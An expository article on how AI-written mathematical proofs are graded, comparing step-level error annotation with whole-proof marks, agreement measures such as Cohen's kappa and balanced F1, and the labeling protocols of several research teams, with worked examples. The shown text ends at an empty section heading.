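# Step-level error annotation and whole-proof marks in judging AI mathematical reasoning

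## Judging a proof by its steps or as a whole

A mathematical proof is a sequence of statements that ends in the claim, where each statement follows from the assumptions, known results or earlier statements. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Graders commonly check whether these proofs are correct in one of two ways. They can go through the argument one step at a time and report the first step that fails, or they can read the whole proof and give it a single mark, which may be a verdict of valid or invalid or a score such as 5 out of 7. Researchers use both methods to compare models and to train them.

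### Why a right answer is not enough

Many tests of AI mathematics avoid proofs. They use questions with a single answer, usually a number or a formula, and a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This takes little effort, but it cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess or from two mistakes that cancel. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* that many proof problems have no final answer to check. Such a problem already states the conclusion, so a model can copy it without proving anything.

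In 2024 a right answer on a hard problem was weak evidence of a right argument. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked experts with doctoral-level training to inspect solutions by open models that are now long obsolete. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to one set of olympiad-level problems. A year later Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had human judges read the proofs behind correct answers to competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on answers alone, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Because the two drops differ so much, no fixed discount can turn an answer score into a proof score, and the quality of o3's proofs could not have been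 predicted from its answers. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much steeper fall for xAI's Grok 3 mini, from 71.5% on answers to 6.0% once the steps also had to be right. Machine judges checked those steps, so some of the fall may reflect their strictness.

Newer models do better, and the gap between right answers and right reasoning may be closing for the best ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that it shrinks for the largest and best models. The gap remains on research-level problems. In *IMProofBench*, a problem set that they keep updating, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on follow-up questions with checkable answers and completely solved an estimated 49% of the proof problems. The first figure covers 40 problems and the second 62, so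 the difference is only a rough guide. The correlation between the answer scores and experts' marks for the proofs is more informative. It was 0.51, which means that answers help predict the quality of proofs, but not well enough to replace reading them.

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every inference, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. But most proofs that people and models write are informal, and Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation into formal language as brittle. Formal proofs are also harder for models to produce. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 90% and 97% from August to October 2026 on research questions with final answers. On a separate set of research results that called for a Lean proof, it scored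 35.8%, and the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 47.2%. Even that set was a favorable selection, because a human reviewer had kept only statements whose proofs could reasonably be formalized. A person or another model still has to read and judge proofs that aren't formalized.

### What the two judgments are

To judge a proof by its steps, someone first has to divide it into numbered steps, the smallest parts that receive their own labels. The label is usually "correct" or "incorrect". Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also let their labelers choose "neutral", for instance when a step was technically valid but misleading.

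Graders often report a single number, the first-error index, instead of a full set of labels. For a proof with steps *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁, Zheng and colleagues define it as an integer *i* between −1 and *n* − 1. If *i* is 0 or more, step *s*ᵢ contains the earliest error, and −1 means that the grader found none. Counting starts at 0, so an index of 2 refers to the third step. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a slightly different criterion, the earliest step that makes the proof "mathematically unreliable". Graders stop at the first error because correctness becomes hard to define after it. For example, if a step wrongly gives *x* = 2 when the true value is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value.

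A whole-proof mark is a single judgment of the entire argument. It can be a verdict of valid or invalid, or a score that allows partial credit for an incomplete or flawed proof. Mathematics competitions often score proofs from 0 to 7, and graders may use a marking scheme that lists what earns or loses points on a particular problem.

In principle, the first-error index already contains the verdict on the whole proof, since −1 means the proof is valid and any other index means it is invalid. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an easy answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes two instructions for machine graders. One tells the model to read from the beginning and stop at the first step that is wrong or unjustified. The other tells it to act as a coordinator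 at the International Mathematical Olympiad and accept a solution only if every step is correct and justified. Both produce a verdict of valid or invalid, and two perfect graders, one following each instruction, should always agree.

Partial credit breaks this equivalence because a proof can score well despite a fatal error, meaning one that stops it from establishing its conclusion. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, describes a large group of AI-written proofs that scored around 0.75 out of 1. They looked plausible and had a sound structure, but each contained a few subtle, fatal gaps. On analysis problems, models averaged about 0.88, but the share of their proofs that reached the passing score of 0.9 was noticeably lower. The average therefore makes those models look better than the pass rate does.

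### A worked example

The claim is that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for every odd positive integer *n*. Here is a proof in six steps.

- Step 0. Write *n* = 2*k* + 1 with *k* at least 1.
- Step 1. Then *n*³ − *n* = 4*k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1).
- Step 2. To show that this number is divisible by 24, it is enough to show that it is divisible by 4 and by 6.
- Step 3. It is divisible by 4, because 4 is a factor of the expression in step 1.
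- Step 4. The product *k*(*k* + 1)(2*k* + 1) is six times the sum of the first *k* squares, so the number is divisible by 6.
- Step 5. So *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24.

The claim is true. For *n* = 5, for example, the number is 120, which is 5 × 24. A grader who checked only the conclusion would find nothing wrong, but the argument has two defects. Step 0 omits the case *n* = 1, where *k* would be 0, although the claim holds there too because *n*³ − *n* is 0. Step 2 relies on a false rule, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The proof still contains everything a correct one needs, because Steps 1 and 4 together give *n*³ − *n* = 4 × 6 × (1² + 2² + … + *k*²), which is 24 times a whole number.

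Careful graders can disagree about whether a missing trivial case counts as an error, and therefore about which defect is the first error. The form of each output is the same either way.

| Judgment | Form of the output | What a grader might hand in here |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | One label per step, often only up to the first error | "Correct" for any steps before the first error, then "incorrect" |
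| First-error index | One integer from −1 to 5 | 0 or 2, depending on the grader |
| Verdict | Valid or invalid, often with a written reason | "Invalid: divisibility by 4 and 6 does not give divisibility by 24" |
| Partial credit | An integer from 0 to 7, ideally with its derivation | "5: credit for the factorization and the sum of squares, two points off for step 2" |

The 5 in the last row is only an illustration; another marking scheme could produce a 4 or a 6. A reader given only the index 2 knows where to look but can't tell that the proof is one line away from being correct, while a reader given only the 5 knows that the attempt came close but has to search for the error. Graders can supply some of the missing information by writing more. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt that requires the integer mark, an account of how the points add up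 to it, and a list of specific errors, which may be empty only for a 7.

### Reliability and validity

A judgment of a proof is reliable if another grader reading the same six steps would return the same judgment, and valid if it captures what matters about the proof. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. A grader who sometimes overlooks false rules when tired adds random error. A grader whose policy is to ignore every missing case adds systematic error, which grading the proofs again will not reveal because the same error occurs each time.

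High agreement therefore does not prove validity. Caban (2026) argues this about tests of AI agents in *Measurement Without Validity*, where raters can agree perfectly about material that is itself distorted. In proof grading, two graders who read only the last line would agree on every attempt at the claim about *n*³ − *n*, because every attempt ends in the same true sentence, but their verdicts would be worthless because neither had checked the reasoning.

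Validity also depends on what the judgment is for. A mathematician who wants to cite the result needs to know whether the proof, as written, establishes it, and may well reject the proof over step 2. A teacher may want to know how much of the work the author managed, and 5 out of 7 is a better answer to that than "invalid". Someone who wants to repair the proof needs to know where the fault is. So the outputs in the table can differ in how favorable they are without any grader having made a mistake.

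*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, uses "agreement" only for how close two assessments are, and "reliability" only for how well an assessment tells the patients in a population apart. Caban, like many who write about AI evaluation, uses "inter-rater reliability" for agreement between raters, and "reliability" has that broader sense here.

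### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same judgment. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal, and the same arithmetic applies to two graders judging 20 proofs. Suppose both graders call the same 6 proofs invalid and the same 11 valid, but the first calls the other 3 valid and the second calls them invalid. They agree on 17 of 20 proofs, so raw agreement is 0.85.

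Some of that agreement would arise even if neither grader read anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. In the example, the first grader calls 30% of the proofs invalid and the second 45%. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

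The correction matters most when one verdict dominates, as when models fail most of the problems. If each grader calls 180 of 200 proofs invalid and they again agree on 85%, chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa drops to about 0.17, because 85% agreement is now only slightly better than chance.

Kappa in this form suits two fixed graders and unordered categories. Scores are ordered, but plain kappa treats marks of 2 and 3 as disagreeing just as much as marks of 0 and 3. In Schmitt and colleagues' study, for example, graders using a scale from 0 to 3 gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40, but their marks were within one point of each other in 89.6%. Caban recommends weighted kappa for ordered scales and, for three or more graders, other statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

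For scores, a common alternative is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a grader's marks and a set of reference marks. If experts give four proofs 7, 5, 2 and 0, and a grader gives them 6, 5, 4 and 1, the distances are 1, 0, 2 and 1, and the mean absolute error is 1.0. Ma and colleagues reached 0.926 with their best machine grader on the 0–7 scale. The measure does not show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh; the grader in the example is half a point too generous on average. It also does not reflect where on the scale an error falls. Marking a 7 as a 6 counts the same as marking a 2 as a 3, although only the first is likely to change a verdict.

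The last measure applies mainly to verifiers, which are models that judge proofs. A verifier can score well on a collection of mostly correct proofs by accepting everything, or on a collection of mostly wrong ones by rejecting everything. To guard against this, Zheng and colleagues compute accuracy separately on the flawed items (*a*) and the correct items (*b*) and take the harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which they call the F1 score. Balanced F1 is a safer name, because F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

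Suppose a verifier checks 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones. It accepts 90 of the correct proofs and rejects 80 of the flawed ones, but identifies the first error in only 60 of them. If the task is to find the first error, *a* is 0.60 and balanced F1 is 0.72. If a verdict is enough, *a* is 0.80 and balanced F1 is about 0.85. *FaithSieve* scores the two tasks separately, as exact accuracy and binary accuracy. A verifier that accepted all 200 proofs would have a plain accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of zero on either task.

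## How step labels are made

Researchers need reference labels to score a verifier on individual steps, and most of these labels come from people who read solutions line by line. Researchers must first decide how to divide a solution into steps, what annotators may look at, what counts as an error, and whether to keep labeling after the first error. Five teams made these choices differently between 2022 and 2026, so the same solution can get five different sets of labels.

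A solution that OpenAI published with its labels illustrates the differences. The problem was to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. A model answered in sixteen steps.

- Steps 0 and 1 restate the task and propose to factor both numbers into primes.
- Step 2 gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴. This is wrong, because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The correct factorization is 2⁶ × 5⁵.
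- Steps 3 to 12 factor 20! without a mistake.
- Step 13 states the correct rule, which is to take the lowest power of each shared prime.
- Steps 14 and 15 apply the rule to the wrong factorization from step 2 and arrive at 320,000. The correct answer is 40,000.

### Cutting the solution into steps

The two oldest protocols use line breaks to separate steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used models that wrote solutions to grade-school word problems with one step per line. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to do the same. This takes almost no work, but a stray line break can create an empty step. Uesato and colleagues reproduce a solution that they considered correct but an annotator marked wrong because of a blank step before the final answer.

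Dividing solutions into steps was harder for Zheng and colleagues, because their solutions came from twelve models that used line breaks differently. Some models broke lines so often that a step was not a complete thought, while others put several inferences in one step. The team removed every line break and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, insert new ones. The model also changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases. The team discarded any solution whose final answer had changed, but smaller changes may remain.

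In the two newest protocols, which deal mostly with proofs, the model that writes the proof also marks where each step begins and ends. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses responses from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and similar contests, and excludes responses made up of a few long, dense steps. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses problems at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams.

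Where a solution is cut into steps affects both the labels and the statistics. Joining steps 2 and 3 of the example would put a true remark about 20! under the label "incorrect". A proof with one mistake has 75% of its steps correct when it is cut into four steps, and 94% when it is cut into sixteen. This makes shares of correct steps hard to compare between datasets, or between models that write steps of different lengths.

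### What annotators look at

Uesato and colleagues gave labelers the problem, the model's solution and a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing labelers toward one route to the answer. They still showed the correct final answer, which can help a labeler who has misunderstood the problem.

Zheng and colleagues found that their experts hesitated over olympiad problems when they were unsure of the right approach, even though they only had to check a solution. This slowed their work and lowered its quality. The team gave the experts reference solutions and told them to keep checking every step of the model's own argument.

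Pandit and colleagues gave annotators official solutions, warned them that other approaches may be valid, and let them use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. Kong and colleagues gave annotators the problem, any official solution, and assessments of the proof by other models, including guesses at the first wrong step. They told annotators not to trust these assessments by default.

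Showing annotators a reference solution or a model-written assessment can bias their labels toward it. When Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to correct mistaken steps, some corrections followed the reference solution too closely, even though the model's earlier steps belonged to a different, valid approach. This is only indirect support for withholding the reference, because correcting a step is a different task from labeling it. Model-written assessments carry a further risk because the labels are later used to test models. If an annotator misses an error because the model's assessment missed it, verifiers that miss the same error will appear more accurate than they are.

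A labeler who sees a final answer of 320,000 next to the correct answer of 40,000 knows that there is a mistake to find. This was the usual situation in the main phase of Lightman and colleagues' project. They mostly picked solutions that had a wrong answer but that their best verifier rated highly, and only 13% of the solutions in that phase ended with the correct answer. Someone who reads a proof of a stated claim gets no such hint, so these labels may not tell us much about how well people find mistakes in proofs.

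### What counts as an error

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that a solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The second condition covers steps that contain nothing false but commit the solution to a plan that cannot work.

Lightman and colleagues used three labels, positive, neutral and negative, and described neutral in two ways. In their main account, neutral is for ambiguous steps. In their account of the labeling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, but does not move the solution forward. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress, and every other step is negative. The published example follows the second description, since steps 0 and 1 are true but got a 0, the code for neutral, because they make no progress.

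On that description, a true step can be labeled negative. The instructions for the main phase allow about 30 seconds to check a step, and a step that needs pencil and paper counts as bad because the model has not explained it well enough. The negative label therefore covers both false statements and badly explained ones. However, under the same instructions, a reasonable attempt can earn the top rating even if it leads nowhere. An annotator following the 2022 definition could call that attempt a major mistake if it later had to be undone.

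Zheng and colleagues listed four kinds of error for their experts.

- Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, algebra or uses of a formula.
- Logical errors are invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions.
- Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of the problem or of a mathematical idea.
- Completeness errors are missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid.

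The list was only a guide, and the team encouraged the experts to use their own judgment. The experts did not record the kind of error they found, because the team considered sorting errors by kind intractable. The labels therefore don't show how many errors were false statements and how many were gaps, meaning inferences without a needed justification.

Pandit and colleagues give the strictest definition of a correct step. It must be computed correctly and follow from earlier correct steps. If a step uses a theorem, annotators check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the step applies its conclusion properly. If the model writes that a second case is similar to the first, they check that the first argument carries over. They also record every error, "no matter how minor".

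A missing case is hard to label step by step because the error lies in something the model did not write. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, the annotator marks the last step if the whole proof omits a case. If only an intermediate result omits one, the annotator marks the step that states the result and all later steps that depend on it. The instructions for PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, are similar. In one example, a solution to *x*² + *x* = 0 divides by *x* and never returns to the case *x* = 0, and the final answer gets the bad rating, not the division.

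The choice of which step to mark for an omission can change the first-error index. For example, a six-step proof that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for odd *n* leaves out *n* = 1 in step 0 and uses a false rule in step 2. An annotator who treats the omission as a missing case in the whole proof marks it at step 5 instead of step 0, so the first error becomes the false rule in step 2.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

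Kong and colleagues also classify errors as fatal or recoverable. Their examples of fatal errors include proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error is a local mistake, such as a slip in notation or a minor algebraic error, that can be fixed with a small correction or an added justification without changing the strategy. For each proof, annotators record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, and write a comment on the whole argument.

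One of their examples is a proof of the isoperimetric theorem in the plane, which states that of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The model looked for a condition that every shortest curve must satisfy. In step 5 it concluded that the curvature, the rate at which the curve turns, equals a constant λ. But it had defined the normal vector as pointing to the right of the direction of travel and then used a formula for one that points left, so the curvature should have been −λ. That is still a constant, and a closed curve with constant curvature is a circle whatever the sign. The experts labeled step 5 as recoverable.

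The fatal error was in step 9, where the model argued that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. The proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. Without that, the same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because *n*² is larger than *n* for every *n* above 1, so only 1 can be the largest.

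The sign in step 5 and the missing existence proof in step 9 are easy to tell apart, but other errors are not. The false rule in the proof about *n*³ − *n* fits both definitions because it stops the proof from establishing its conclusion, but correcting one line repairs it without a change of strategy. Kong and colleagues told annotators to flag doubtful cases for discussion, so the labels for those cases depend on the discussion.

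### Where labeling stops

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in each solution. They then labeled every step before it "correct" and labeled that step and all later ones "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Each label describes the solution up to that point, so a late step can be labeled "incorrect" even if the step itself is true.

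In phase 1 of Lightman and colleagues' labeling, which supplied about 5% of the data, labelers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable but unproductive steps. In phase 2, a model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step and also rated some alternatives to it. In the published example, the labeler rated four alternatives to step 2, three neutral and one negative, and spent a little over four and a half minutes on the whole task.

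The table shows how the five protocols would treat the sixteen steps. Only the labels in the second row are real, and the others come from applying each team's written rules.

| Protocol | What annotators record | Labels for the sixteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | The first major mistake | 0–1 correct, 2–15 incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues, phase 2 | Positive, neutral or negative, up to the first negative | 0–1 neutral, 2 negative, 3–15 unlabeled |
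| Zheng and colleagues | The first-error index | 2 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Correct or incorrect for every step | 0–1 and 3–13 correct, 2 and 14–15 incorrect |
| Kong and colleagues | The first fatal error and the recoverable errors before it | Fatal error at 2, no recoverable errors |

All five protocols locate the mistake in step 2, but they treat the eleven sound steps after it differently. One labels them incorrect, another labels them correct, and the other three leave them unlabeled.

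### Whether to stop at the first error

Lightman and colleagues had two reasons to stop labeling at the first mistake. First, it simplified their comparison between training on step labels and training on whole-solution labels. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one. Second, marking that location adds almost no work, since judging whether a solution is correct already means looking for the first mistake.

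The first reason applies only to that experiment. The second is a good reason for anyone who wants only a strict verdict, but it depends on the first error settling the verdict, and a recoverable error may not.

Zheng and colleagues give the reason that a later step may be valid algebra on a wrong number. This applies to steps 14 and 15 in the example, but not to steps 3 to 13, which don't use the wrong factorization and which anyone can check. The ambiguity affects only the steps that depend on the error, and a convention can remove it. Pandit and colleagues chose one when they ruled out "error carried forward", the practice of judging a later step on its own logic even if it uses an earlier wrong result. In their toy example, a model writes that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. They count both steps as incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8.

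Under that convention, annotators must trace which steps depend on which, and the number of incorrect steps no longer equals the number of mistakes. Pandit and colleagues labeled 1,860 steps, 780 of them as incorrect, but one early mistake can account for many of these if later steps depend on it.

Kong and colleagues object that annotators who stop at the first error may give weight to something trivial and miss what invalidates the proof. They report that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before a more serious failure. In the isoperimetric proof, a first-error index of 5 would point the reader to a sign error, and a reader who corrected it might then believe the proof was complete.

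This point is strongest for a protocol that records every slip and weaker for one that asks only for major mistakes, though the wrong sign in step 5 is still incorrect information and could count even there. Kong and colleagues kept a stopping point but changed the kind of error that ends the labeling. Their annotators read the whole proof but need not record errors after the first fatal one, since the proof has already failed.

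The new category also leaves the verdict unclear for proofs with only recoverable errors. Kong and colleagues write that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a proof. But when they use a model to score verifiers against the expert labels, they tell it to treat any proof with a recoverable error as incorrect. A verifier therefore scores zero for accepting a proof whose only error is a slip in notation. Researchers who use these labels should check which standard a reported score follows.

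Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that many newer models write out long chains of working in which they make a mistake, then go back and correct it. Labels that stop at the first error, or that count everything after it as wrong, cannot record the recovery. If the model in the example had calculated after step 2 that 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000 and corrected the factorization, the first-error index would still be 2, even if the model went on to the right answer. The team instead uses two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or begins a sound new approach is correct.

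Yang and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are verifiers trained to score each step of a solution, on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. Solutions in the first set had no mistakes, while those in the second contained mistakes that were later corrected. The best verifier accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second, and the weakest accepted 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues counted self-corrected solutions as correct, but if the aim is to find false steps, a verifier that rejects such a solution because of the mistake has not necessarily failed.

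I expect this objection to matter more for a model's working than for a finished proof. Someone grading working may want to give credit for recovering from a mistake, but a proof submitted for judgment should not contain false starts. Pandit and colleagues count a whole response as wrong if any step is wrong, even if the model later retracts that step.

### Checking the annotators

Most of the teams tested their annotators before relying on them. Uesato and colleagues chose test solutions for which three researchers agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to find that mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 did. Lightman and colleagues used 30 screening questions and admitted labelers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers had marked every step that someone could reasonably call incorrect, so a question could have more than one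 right answer.

The first test avoids ambiguity by using only solutions on which the researchers agree, while the second allows for reasonable disagreement about which steps to object to. Neither test shows how consistently the admitted annotators would judge doubtful cases.

Lightman and colleagues kept checking labelers during the work by mixing another 10 to 20 control problems into each of the ten rounds of phase 2. They removed labelers whose quality slipped too far and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed the control questions and the labels from unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. Uesato and colleagues gave 20% of their training problems to a second annotator and dropped anyone who agreed with the other annotators less than 75% of the time. This removed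 4 of the 21 annotators and about a fifth of the data.

Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth until three gave the same index. The team discarded the solution if no three of the five experts agreed, which happened for about 30% of all solutions. It also discarded the rare solutions in which the experts found no error but the final answer differed from the reference. These were mostly for olympiad-level problems.

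Removing the solutions on which five trained mathematicians could not agree makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the collection easier than the material it came from, because the removed solutions probably contain subtle or debatable errors. A verifier's score on the remaining 3,400 solutions measures its performance on errors that experts can agree about, and it would probably do worse on the others.

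Pandit and colleagues focused on review instead. They labeled three responses themselves, compared notes with the annotators and revised the instructions. Each response then went through a first annotation and three rounds of review. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a response took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. That comes to 510 hours for 200 responses, consistent with the team's figure of more than 500. The longest took up to four hours.

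### Labels without human annotators

At that price, most teams can't afford human labels for a million steps, so many have a model produce them. One common method estimates a step's label by having a model complete the solution from that step several times, then using a program to check the final answers. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. They used eight completions per step, and labeling nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

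Such a label measures whether a particular model can still reach the answer from that point, not whether the step is true. If the model is too weak to finish the problem, even a sound step gets a bad label. A false step can also get a good label, because the model may correct the mistake. In the example about 20!, a capable model could correct the wrong factorization in step 2 and still answer 40,000, and step 2 would then count as correct.

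The labels depend partly on which model completes the solutions. Yang and colleagues labeled the steps of 1,000 solutions with two different models and got the same label for only 79% of them, with lower agreement for longer solutions. The second half of the 2022 definition of a major mistake also concerns whether the correct solution can still be reached, but a person judges this, and a step that a solver would have to undo counts as a mistake, whereas the automatic method gives credit for undoing it. The automatic method also needs a final answer to check, so it cannot label a proof of a stated claim unless something else judges the completed proofs.

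Another cheap way to get labels is to add errors to correct solutions. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them with errors of a chosen type, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. Because the researchers know what GPT-4o was supposed to change, they don't have to search for each error or work out its type. The collection has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and found the change correct and reasonable in more than 92% of them.

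Some of the planted defects would not count as errors under the human protocols. One category is redundant steps, which Song and colleagues note do not affect correctness. A PRM800K labeler would normally mark a true but redundant step as neutral, whereas here the verifier should report it as a defect.

Pandit and colleagues add that errors a model inserts on request may not resemble those models make when trying to solve a problem. In the isoperimetric proof, the fatal error was a missing argument, a gap the model apparently did not detect. Planted errors can show which types of defect a verifier detects, but a good score on them is weak evidence that the verifier would have caught this omission.

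## How whole-proof marks are made

A grader who marks a whole proof looks for the same errors as a step labeler, but must combine them into one verdict or number. Much of the method comes from mathematics competitions, which traditionally mark proofs out of 7.

*Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) explains whole-proof marking to the people who write marking schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a proof contest. The grader first decides whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem. If so, the grader starts at 7 and takes points off for flaws, which usually leaves a score from 5 to 7. If not, the grader starts at 0 and gives points for progress, usually no more than 2. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare and occur mostly on two-part problems or when it is hard to say whether the contestant has solved the problem.

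*Contest Rules FAQs*, an unofficial guide on Chen's website, explains what the scores usually mean. A 6 is for a tiny slip that the contestant could repair, and a 5 is for a small gap or mistake that isn't central to the argument. A 2 is for a lot of genuine progress, and a 1 is for some significant progress. Special cases and pages of routine work get 0.

### Verdicts

Thirteen judges marked the 5,062 proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' Open Proof Corpus as correct or incorrect, with a short justification for each verdict. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They could also highlight sentences, decline to grade, or flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

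Under the instructions, a proof counted as correct if it earned at least 5 points out of 7. It could pass with an easily fixed computational slip, a missing edge case that was easily proved, or a skipped step that took little work to fill in. It failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, generalized from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that could not be found with a quick search. The team had told the models not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model could not derive any step it dismissed as trivial.

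*How to Use the Grading Tool*, from INSAIT, the institute in Sofia where part of that team works, repeats these rules almost word for word. But judges using the tool give a score as well as written feedback, with 6 or 7 for a correct proof and 0 or 1 for an incorrect one. A proof worth exactly 5 counts as correct, though the form does not offer 5 as a score. Judges can also select a passage and attach a note such as "first mistake" or "arithmetic error".

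The form has one box for proofs that a judge cannot follow, which go to another judge, and a separate box for proofs that are too tedious to check, which are not reassigned. If judges use the second box often, the graded collection will underrepresent long, convoluted proofs, in which errors may be especially hard to find.

After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed up to four possible problems but gave no verdict. Judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the team compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change, and found no significant difference. The check covered only verdicts, so judges may still have come to cite the errors that the summary pointed out and overlook others.

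### Scores between valid and invalid

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems from Google DeepMind. Its basic scale has four scores: 7 for correct, 6 for almost correct, 1 for partial progress and 0 for incorrect, but human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

Each problem also has its own grading guidelines, and the team's instructions to its machine grader explain how these fit the scale. A 6 requires a sound core argument, so a proof that leaves out a major component cannot get a 6. A 1 is only for progress mentioned in that problem's guidelines. A solution with abandoned false starts can earn a 7 if it ends in a complete proof. Pandit and colleagues would count the same response as wrong, because their rule for step labels makes no allowance for retractions.

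The same team built IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-marked proofs for testing machine graders. They sort the human marks into four groups (7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0) and ask the machine to name each proof's group. To measure the average error, they convert the machine's answers to 7, 6, 1 and 0. Correct answers for proofs marked 3 and 4 therefore become 1 and 6. Even a grader that named every group correctly would have an average error of 3.9%.

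*QEDBENCH* scores university-level proofs as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, while an oversight in the exposition gets 0.9, the lowest passing score. The step from 0.75 to 0.9 is smaller than any step below it, which is one reason a model's average score can look better than its pass rate. A 0 can also mean that the model returned nothing after repeated attempts. The 48 expert graders worked only on problems in the fields where they publish. Two of them marked each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

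For research-level problems, Schmitt and colleagues had each question's author grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The grades are 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a full solution. In one published example, the task was to find a closed formula for the number of certain graphs. An answer with a correct sum that still had to be worked out term by term earned a 2, and one with a closed formula earned a 3.

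The author also answers eight yes-or-no questions. Four are about errors: faulty logic, invented results, wrong calculations and conceptual misunderstandings. The other four are about whether the model understood the problem, reached correct conclusions, found key insights and produced useful reasoning. An author knows better than most people what counts as progress on their own problem. But authors grade only their own problems, so a low average on one problem may reflect strict grading as much as difficulty.

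### A marking scheme for one problem

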